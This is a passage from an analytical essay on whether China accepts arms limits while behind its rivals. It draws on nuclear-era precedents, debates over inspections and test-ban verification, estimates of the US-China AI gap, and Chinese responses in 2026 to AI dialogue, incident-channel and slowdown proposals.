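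*Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a dissertation on these negotiations, finds that China regarded its pledges as political commitments and tied its compliance to the general state of relations with the United States. American missile defence plans, for example, made China less willing to support nonproliferation. China took the same attitude to voluntary multilateral promises. In the late 1990s it stopped reporting its arms trade to a United Nations register, in protest at the United States listing its sales to Taiwan there.

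This record suggests that China's signature has some value but can't be taken for granted. China did stop some sales that it had promised to stop, but Chinese companies exploited loose wording, and Beijing treated compliance as something it could withdraw when relations worsened. Dodge and Hochberg's prediction of evasion fits the component sales better than it fits the end of nuclear cooperation with Iran, where China gave up business in return for something it wanted.

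### The alleged test of June 2020

A more serious accusation concerns the test ban. On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusations "outright lies", as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026) reported.

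The United States dates one alleged Chinese test to 22 June 2020, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026). Billingslea photographed China's empty seats in Vienna the same day. American officials put the yield at 10 tons, about one ten-thousandth that of China's test in May 1995.

The treaty's monitoring network can't settle the matter. It is designed to have 321 stations, which detect vibrations in the ground, the sea and the air and sample the air for radioactive particles. The organisation that runs it said that it had detected two seismic events that day, both far smaller than the nuclear explosions the network can currently detect reliably. Small Wars Journal (2026) was wrong to treat this as proof that no nuclear test had occurred, because the network cannot reliably detect a 10-ton explosion. The two events don't show that there was a test either. The Chinese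 experts had raised this problem in 1993, when they told their American visitors that it was disputable whether anyone could detect secret tests below 1,000 tons.

*Understanding China's Nuclear Testing Motivations* (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, presents the argument of the university's Julien de Troullioud de Lanversin that China's short history of nuclear testing might influence its decisions. A country that has conducted only a few dozen tests has more left to learn from another one. The disadvantage China accepted by joining the test ban while behind therefore also gave it a possible motive to break the ban.

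Even if an explosion took place, its purpose would be uncertain. An American physicist at the 1993 meeting said that a yield of 10 to 30 tons could provide neutrons and gamma rays for experiments, whereas developing small battlefield weapons or testing the first stage of a hydrogen bomb might take about 1,000 tons. One of the Chinese hosts raised the possibility of a failed safety experiment. Laboratories sometimes detonate a warhead's explosives at a single point to check that an accident would not set off a nuclear blast. He said that an experiment meant to release the energy of less than 10 kilograms of explosive could accidentally release that of several dozen tons. Such a failure would still violate a ban on all nuclear explosions, but it would be weaker evidence of a plan to cheat.

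The test-ban treaty's legal status also complicates the charge. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it, so they are obliged only not to defeat its purpose. In October 2025 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, quoted by Global Times (2025), defended China's record by citing progress in certifying monitoring stations. China has 12 stations, by Sha's count. Hosting them is a real contribution, but China could still carry out a test too small for them to detect.

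On-site inspections could help check Washington's accusation that China has violated the test ban treaty, because inspectors can look for traces that distant instruments miss. But the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *A new look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that members can request them only after the treaty comes into force, which requires ratification by both China and the United States. China says it has nothing to hide, but neither country has ratified the treaty, which is partly why the best means of checking the accusation is unavailable.

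The American government draws a different conclusion. At a United Nations event on 8 October 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, argued that the monitoring system could not verify a ban on explosions of every size, and his delegation's announcement called the treaty "unverifiable". He is right about very small tests, at least until inspections are possible. But the system is much better at detecting tests large enough to show that a new hydrogen bomb works, and those tests would do the most to help China close the gap with the United States.

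In May 2026, Britain, France and the United States proposed that the five nuclear powers discuss ways to detect nuclear tests of any yield. The talks could lead to visits to one another's test sites. Their prospects are uncertain, however, and several diplomats described Yeaw's presentation as confrontational. A visit six years later might not establish what happened in June 2020, but regular visits would make another small test much harder to hide.

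## Whether a state that is far behind accepts limits

In 2020 China said it was too far behind to join nuclear talks. McGuire expects China to negotiate over AI once it is further behind, because it would then fear American AI enough to want limits. But if a wide gap is a reason to refuse, his plan would make refusal more likely.

Other countries have also had to decide whether to accept limits while behind. There are four competing explanations for what they did: pressure (the leader threatened to pull further ahead), parity (the weaker side had nearly caught up), fear of catastrophe, and the cost of the race.

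### Five offers, 1922 to 1987

| | Balance at the time | Foreign inspectors | Answer | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan behind the US and Britain | None | Japan accepted three-fifths of their battleship tonnage, then gave notice in 1934 | Cost, then a demand for parity |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No Soviet bombs, about nine American | Many | Soviet Union refused | Lack of parity |
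| Hotline and partial test ban, 1963 | Roughly 4,000 Soviet warheads, 28,000 American | None | Soviet Union accepted | Fear |
| SALT I, 1972 | Near parity | None | Soviet Union accepted | Parity, helped by satellites |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union ahead in the missiles concerned | Yes | Soviet Union accepted | Pressure and cost, once inspections were safer |

Japan is the best precedent for McGuire's plan. It went to the Washington conference wanting seven tons of battleships for every ten the United States had, and settled for six. The navy already took nearly a third of the national budget, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, believed the United States would outbuild Japan by far more than ten to six in an unlimited race. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications in places such as the Philippines and Hong Kong.

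The naval treaty needed no inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) points out that battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Japan accepted the lower ratio for about fourteen years because of cost, but many of its officers never did. In the talks of 1934 to 1936, Japan demanded an equal ceiling, called a "common upper limit", and left when the others refused.

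The Baruch Plan is the best precedent against McGuire. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, with inspectors free to enter any country. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their bombs first and settle the controls later. Even if everyone had complied with Baruch's plan, only the Americans would have known how to build a working bomb. The American monopoly was the widest possible lead, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

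McGuire could fairly reply that Stalin had spies in the American bomb programme and good reason to think he could catch up. Katō, by contrast, thought Japan could not win the race. This difference helps to explain why Japan accepted an offer in 1922 and the Soviet Union refused one in 1946. Whether the weaker side expects to catch up seems to matter more than the size of the gap.

In the 1963 agreements, the Soviet Union accepted a limit when it had about a seventh as many warheads as the United States, a wider gap than China faces today. Fear after the Cuban crisis best explains the timing, although the two sides had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and people in many countries were angry about radioactive fallout. But the crisis did not get inspectors into the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman describe in an appendix how the two sides accepted inspections of underground tests in principle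 but could not agree on how many, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. The limit did not stop the Soviet Union from catching up, because it could still test underground and build warheads. In the late 1970s it overtook the United States in total warheads.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a small exception to McGuire's claim that no substantive arms control came before the Cuban missile crisis. It banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and let members inspect one another's stations, where the Soviet Union had few secrets to protect.

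Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, explains Cold War arms control differently, arguing that the superpowers used it partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The Soviet Union was behind the United States but ahead of everyone else, including China, which had not yet tested a bomb in 1963. China is in a similar position in AI, so a limit that also held back other countries could have some appeal for it.

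The Soviet Union refused a missile freeze when it was far behind the United States and accepted one in SALT I after it had caught up. When the United States proposed freezing the number of strategic missiles in January 1964, it had more than 800 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had about 200. By 1972, when the two agreed to freeze their launchers for such missiles, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 and the United States had 1,054. Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to better satellites, which let each side count the other's silos without sending anyone. The missile balance and the satellites changed over the same eight years, so comparing 1964 with 1972 can't separate their effects. Better satellites explain well how Washington could trust a freeze, but they explain Moscow's change of mind less well, since American officials had been announcing their missile numbers in public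 all along.

Moscow could also accept limits without thinking that Washington was being generous. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and advantage at once in the missile defence treaty signed alongside the freeze. A weaker state can gain from signing even when it rightly suspects that its rival wants an advantage.

People who favour pressure often cite the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up these missiles. Moscow refused, because the Soviet Union had hundreds and the United States had none in Europe. It walked out of the talks when American missiles began to arrive in 1983, came back in 1985, and signed in 1987, agreeing to destroy 1,846 missiles to the Americans' 846. The deployments probably helped.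 But the United States had been the side that was behind, and it got a deal by building the missiles it lacked. Applied to AI, this precedent would favour a Chinese buildup.

Cost also mattered. Coe and Vaynman cite independent scholars who put Soviet military spending in the late 1980s at 15 to 17 percent of national output, but they think the decisive change was in the inspections. The Americans had first demanded access "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The later proposal opened one missile factory on each side to inspection and used a sensor to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing how other missiles worked.

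### Why inspection costs the weaker side more

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals fail to agree on arms limits when a deal could usually preserve the same balance of power at lower cost. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a country could open its bases to prove that it was complying. But inspectors would also learn other things there. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal.

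Their condition for the first requirement, leaving out the discounting of future gains, is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which a cheating state loses if caught. G is what that state gains from new weapons compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

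Suppose λ is 10 percent, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. Cheating then has an expected gain of 5, and to deter it, monitoring must catch at least 44 percent of attempts. If G, the prize for cheating, rises to 100, monitoring must catch at least 89 percent. A country that expected a short lead in AI to become decisive would therefore insist on very close monitoring.

The second requirement sets a maximum level of inspection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong country can safely admit inspectors who would catch as many as 70 percent of attempts to cheat, because its forces would survive whatever the inspectors learned. With a prize of 60, any detection rate from 44 to 70 percent would work. If a weaker country is safe only up to 30 percent, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, even if both want the limit and neither plans to cheat.

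Several of Coe and Vaynman's cases suggest that inspection harms the weaker side more, though they do not say that this is always so. Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces between the wars because they would have exposed how little it had in store, the "bareness of the cupboard" in one minister's words. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. They wanted to see sites that included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. China's refusal to admit inspectors is likewise poor evidence that it intends to cheat.

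Fu Cong's defence of Chinese secrecy applies here because exposing the same number of warheads endangers more of a small arsenal. If inspectors discovered where 100 American warheads were stored, thousands more would remain hidden, but finding 100 Chinese warheads in 2020 would have exposed almost a third of the arsenal. A secret American paper from 1963 recognised that access to Soviet territory might reveal targets and make a first strike more likely to destroy Soviet forces.

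The leading state also has secrets to lose. In 1951 the CIA thought the United States would learn more about a closed society from inspections, but that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research. In AI, American companies would worry about Chinese inspectors seeing their models and methods. China would instead risk revealing where it gets its computing power. Some of it comes from smuggled or rented American chips, and an inspector who counted them could show Washington which source to cut off next.

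Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written in May 2026 by a participant in unofficial US-China talks, reports that Chinese experts already fear joint testing could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese AI companies. These experts would probably consider inspection of a model's weights and code unacceptable. Tests that examine only a model's answers would be safer for China but might not satisfy the United States.

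Some AI limits might need no inspectors. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Chinese data centre. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. In one image, blurred colours showed that the cooling fans were turning. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in operation, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

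A limit on the size of data centres could therefore work a little like the battleship treaty, with each side monitoring the other from outside. But the top of that range is almost four times the bottom, which would leave a lot of room for cheating. Satellite images also don't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

### How far behind China is in AI

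The estimates of China's lag in models use quite different methods. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in April 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores proprietary models had already reached. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gave a general estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026.

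Estimates of computing power differ in what they count. Wang compares national capacity, as does Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. Cottier and Bye compare the Horinger site with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Somala and Bye (2026) compare the two chip companies in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, and McGuire compares how much computing power each country's industry produces.

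| Date (2026) | What is compared | Source | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek V4, on the government's tests | CAISI | 8 months |
| May | DeepSeek V4, on tests DeepSeek chose | CAISI | 2 months |
| November | Leading labs | Freedom Frequency | 6 to 9 months |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | Raschka | 93 days |
| November | National computing capacity | Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 |
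| October | National computing capacity | Parrack | 9 to 1 |
| November | Colossus 2 and Horinger | Cottier and Bye | 14 to 1 |
| September | Nvidia's and Huawei's output | Somala and Bye | 25 to 1 |
| May | Computing power produced | McGuire | 50 to 1 |

The model estimates disagree partly because they use different tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent on a widely used set of science questions, close to the 96 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private programming test that CAISI built, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can prepare for public tests, and once every good model scores above 90 percent, a test can't show much difference between them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging all models by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

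How far behind China appears also depends on the skill tested. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that Moonshot's Kimi K3 might have erased the American lead. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same model well behind the best American ones at hacking tasks. Its successor did better on general tests. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a score of 55 on an independent index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of the OpenAI and Google models he lists. These comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released to the public, which was initially the case with Anthropic's Mythos.

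The computing ratios differ mainly because China uses more chips than it makes. A count of production leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle, so it gives a much larger gap than a count of capacity does. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Multiplied together, these figures suggest a gap of about 400 to one. His estimate of quality roughly matches Cottier and Bye's figures, but his estimate of quantity is far from the others and hard to reconcile with them. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese labs he wanted Congress to restrain.

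American models can be only a few months ahead despite a 9 to 1 advantage in computing power because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, but that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast. Chinese labs also save computing power through distillation. But extra chips also let a country run more AI workers, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that this was the larger American advantage.

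### Pressure against parity

McGuire's plan requires Chinese leaders to stop believing they can catch up, but the gap in models has given them little reason to. Chhabra recounts that in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" and also to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Xi's reaction was closer to Stalin's in 1946 than to Katō's in 1922.

The gap in chips is more promising for McGuire's argument. Wang thinks it is still widening, and that Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to competing with the best American ones. The United States also controls part of the chip supply, which gives it leverage it never had over Soviet warheads, but it has to keep using that leverage. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until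 2028 or 2029.

China may not need to match American computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares AI to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough weapons to deter its rival, not as many as its rival has. On this view, China needs only enough chips to train a leading model, although that number is rising quickly and could reach millions by 2030. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, a longer American lead at the frontier would frighten them less than McGuire expects.

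According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers believe Washington does the opposite of what McGuire proposes, seeking negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and relying on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. If they and McGuire are both right, there may be no good time for a deal. If the gap were narrow, China would suspect Washington of trying to stop it catching up, and if the gap were wide, China might want limits that Washington no longer saw any need to accept.

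Recent AI policy partly fits this reading. Washington restricted chip exports to China in 2022, when its lead looked comfortable, and agreed to a new AI dialogue in 2026, after several estimates had put China only months behind. The nuclear record fits less well. The United States proposed international control in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and invited China to talks when it had twelve times as many warheads as China. Chinese observers could answer that both offers were also a form of pressure, but by that reasoning almost any American proposal would confirm their theory.

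Geopolitechs also reports doubts that an American promise would outlast a change of government. A broken agreement would hurt the weaker side more. If both countries slowed down and a later president abandoned the deal, the United States would still have its larger stock of chips, while China would have lost time it had meant to spend catching up.

Parrack's proposal shows how an apparently generous limit could leave China behind. He wants American labs to slow their research but keep deploying AI, and he argues that the United States can do this because of its computing power. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the two countries would be equal in research, but the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power as China left for everything else. A Chinese official who remembered that New START left out stored warheads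 would probably ask what else the limit did not count.

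## How China has answered proposals on AI

The public record contains no American government draft limit on AI, so no Chinese official has yet had to respond to one. Washington has offered China talks on AI and a channel for reporting accidents, and China accepted both. The calls for a slowdown that China attacked in September 2026 came from the heads of American companies, and President Trump also opposed a slowdown. China's answers are therefore good evidence of its attitude to talks and risk reduction, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a limit.

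| Kind of commitment | Proposal | Who made it | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Signed |
| Talks | AI meeting in Geneva, May 2024 | Biden and Xi | Attended, but no second meeting followed |
| Talks | New AI dialogue, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreed |
| Risk reduction | "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, September 2024 | Summit in South Korea | Declined |
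| Risk reduction | Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Biden administration | Agreed |
| Risk reduction | Military AI declaration, February 2026 | Summit in Spain | Declined, as did the United States |
| Risk reduction | AI incident channel, September 2026 | Trump administration | Agreed |
| Limit | Slower frontier development, September 2026 | Heads of US AI companies | Criticised the idea |
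| Limit with verification | Global pause, December 2026 | Dario Amodei | Neither accepted nor refused |

The two military AI declarations don't fit the comparison with nuclear talks well, but they mostly cover how armed forces use AI and don't limit what countries can build.

### The record before 2026

In November 2023 China joined the United States and 26 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, at a summit in Britain on the safety of frontier AI. The signatories recognised that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate in studying the risks, but they did not commit to any restrictions. China also signed a statement at a summit in Paris in February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

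Official talks between China and the United States went less well. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Chinese diplomats used the Geneva meeting of May 2024 to complain about export controls, and that the two governments then did not hold another official conversation about AI for more than two years.

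China did accept one concrete commitment in that period. When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment does not limit either country's arsenal or AI models, and neither side can easily verify it, so it resembles a no-first-use pledge more than New START.

China has become more reluctant to endorse texts on other military uses of AI as those texts have become more specific. It endorsed a brief "call to action" at a summit in The Hague in 2023. The following year it declined to endorse the longer "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 countries supported, including the United States. It has also not endorsed a separate declaration on military AI that the US State Department drafted.

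In February 2026 the United States joined China in declining to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that countries should abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and that China would not enter an AI arms race.

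Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, tried to explain both refusals. In Jin's view, China found the principles vague and objected that nothing in the text offset the advantages of countries that had started early. China was also catching up quickly and wanted to keep its freedom to develop military AI. The United States feared that rules would erode its lead.

This is close to McGuire's account of how China thinks about AI limits. But if Jin is right, the country that was ahead and the country that was behind rejected the same text for opposite reasons, so the episode can't show that being behind makes a country refuse. Jin also thought that both governments doubted anyone could verify rules on military AI. The two refusals are more discouraging because the declaration would have placed little binding obligation on either country.

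### The conditions of 30 August

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. Preparations were slow. In July Chinese officials were still asking what would be on the agenda, partly to decide whom to send, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The question was sensible, because in Geneva American technical experts had faced Chinese diplomats. But Xiao complained in early September that Beijing had not published its own agenda either, which left Americans to propose many of the possible topics.

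On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, an account in the state broadcaster CCTV's network that often signals official thinking, published something closer to a Chinese position. Its post, headlined "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", contained two conditions. The first was that the participating countries jointly draw the line between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition". The second was that Washington prove, before any "substantive" talks, that its own AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

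The condition about drawing a joint line was a demand to help write the rules. CCTV feared that Washington would otherwise call Chinese competition a security threat and turn American safety standards into the world's default. It described the American idea of control as an attempt to impose "an order partly defined by American companies". The complaint was partly about Anthropic's 2025 decision to bar Chinese-controlled companies from its services, for which Anthropic cited US national security. Bloomberg had also learned that Chinese officials feared Anthropic's Mythos model would be used to attack China, and that they had asked why China could not use the model for ordinary purposes.

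China's demand for proof about American companies resembles its earlier demand that the largest nuclear powers cut their arsenals first, but the United States would have to concede much less to meet it. Washington could require audits and disclosure without shrinking the American lead or giving up any chips.

China began talks three weeks later, although Washington had not clearly met either condition. The Illinois audit law that the Center for American Progress credited will not apply until 2028. On the morning of the September summit, Trump posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Beijing may not have regarded the September talks as "substantive", or the conditions may have been an opening bid. Conditions posted on a broadcaster's social media account are easy to drop. In the nuclear case,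 by contrast, Fu Cong was speaking for his ministry when he said in 2020 that the Americans must come down to China's level, and the ministry published the same condition again that October.

### An incident channel within a week

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent presented this as a means of communication, well short of a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that Beijing had wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad", and the official Chinese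 summary did not mention the proposal.

The White House announced an agreement to set up an AI safety channel late on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the next day that they would set up the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications. They also agreed to hold the next meeting of the AI dialogue by November. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

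China thus accepted an American proposal on AI risk within six days and won no relief from export controls in return, at least publicly. The nuclear invitation of December 2019 also asked for no cuts, but China took months to respond and then refused. If Beijing disliked every security arrangement that Washington proposed, it would probably have stalled in September too. Its own experts already favoured a similar arrangement. On 3 September, Xiao had suggested that each government name emergency contact points for AI, which might later grow into a fuller crisis system.

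The channel is nevertheless a very small commitment. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. China can therefore decide for itself what to report. A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, according to the Pentagon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The first real test of the AI channel will be whether one country uses it to report an embarrassing accident that the other has not noticed.

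China's two concrete AI commitments to the United States, on nuclear decisions and on incidents, were both bilateral, and leaders announced each around a summit. This fits poorly with China's usual advice that AI governance belongs at the United Nations, and with its refusal to sign the two multilateral military texts. It fits the nuclear record better, since nuclear talks also started and stopped depending on the state of relations.

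### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent described the next steps on 10 November, a week before travelling to China. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, and to discuss keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He added that they would need to manage new risks together as the technology advanced.

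Comparing tests is still talk, since neither country would have to hold back a model that failed. But it would give both governments a shared idea of what a dangerous result looks like, which they lack now and would need before they could agree on any rule about releasing models.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account mentioned only keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent told reporters that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the meeting included this.

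If Bessent was right, Xi went further than he had with Biden in 2024, when the promise covered only nuclear weapons. McGuire doubted that the two countries would give up AI in any other military field. An unwritten promise to keep a human involved would hardly refute him, because armies can keep a person in the chain of command and still let a machine do most of the work. The phrase "joint guardrails" could mean anything from the incident channel to a ban on certain models, so it is too vague to count as an offer of a limit, let alone China's acceptance of one.

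### The September calls for a slowdown

The proposals that did involve limits came from companies. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for pacing frontier AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk made similar appeals that weekend. Amodei acknowledged that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" but warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He wanted Washington to tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad. He also argued that democratic countries should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead, according to Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026).

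These terms were worse for China than a freeze, because Amodei wanted American companies to slow down only as much as their lead allowed, while export controls slowed Chinese companies whether or not they agreed. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing was "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wanted China's help with safety while denying it computing power.

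Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry about the weekend's appeals on Monday 14 September. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman, replied that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development" of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hinder good governance. The full exchange is in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). Guo rejected the tone of the appeals and mentioned development as the goal, but he did not say that China would refuse to slow down. Reuters had asked him about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger the United States, which gave him something easy to criticize.

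Other official voices were harsher. The Commerce Ministry called the essay more evidence that Washington sought "technological hegemony" in AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. She observes that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy. The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang told Global Times that Amodei conceded the need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao, quoted in the same newspaper, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

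China has always said that the leader should go first. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei and Altman both announced that month that they were slowing their own development, and China could have given their companies some credit for this. Altman said that no amount of "American competitive pressure" could justify recklessness. But Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted by Qi, dismissed the idea that any company would really slow down, saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Nobody outside the companies could easily check who was right. Dodge and Hochberg suspect Chinese companies of the same thing, and verification would be the obvious answer in both cases.

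On 23 September, Amodei proposed a gentler sequence to the UN Security Council, starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then developing ways for governments to check one another's commitments. China would give up little by accepting that ban, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids it to make such weapons. But Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a complaint about American chip controls, and possibly about rules that would favour a few leading companies over open models.

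### The December reply

Late on Sunday 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that the American industry should not pause by itself. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes him as supporting "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try". He was even more doubtful that such a pause would last.

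This was much closer to a reciprocal limit than the September essay had been. Two days later, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026* (2026), Mao Ning replied that China had "noted relevant remarks", but she did not mention a pause. She wanted governments to adjust their regulation of AI and promptly strengthen safeguards against its "getting out of control". She also said that China supported practical cooperation on safety at the United Nations and in other multilateral forums.

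The News International presented this as a Chinese call for global regulation, which is fair but incomplete, because Mao also avoided the question. She did not accept a pause, reject one or name any terms. But her answer was noticeably milder than Guo's in September, with no mention of fearmongering or confrontation.

Mao's answer is weak evidence on whether China objects mainly to the terms of AI proposals or would refuse any freeze. China politely evaded a proposal to bind everyone but attacked a proposal to slow down and tighten export controls, as one would expect if it objected mainly to the terms. But relations had improved since September, with two summits in the meantime, and the Bloomberg reporter had asked a more neutral question than Reuters had, which could also explain the change in tone. A global pause would still be a freeze, and McGuire would expect China to turn it down once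 somebody with authority proposed it.

At the same press conference, Mao answered a question about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a complete ban that no nuclear power has joined. She said that China shared the treaty's final goal, but that disarmament had to take account of "the reality of international security" and proceed step by step. In both answers, China endorsed a distant goal for the whole world and accepted no nearer obligation for itself. Most governments that have nuclear weapons or host leading AI companies do the same.

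### Whether Washington has ever offered a limit

American leaders also resisted proposals to slow or control AI, so these exchanges were not an American offer and a Chinese refusal. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Trump played down the need to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States could not impose a moratorium without losing its edge over China. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, shortly before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also."

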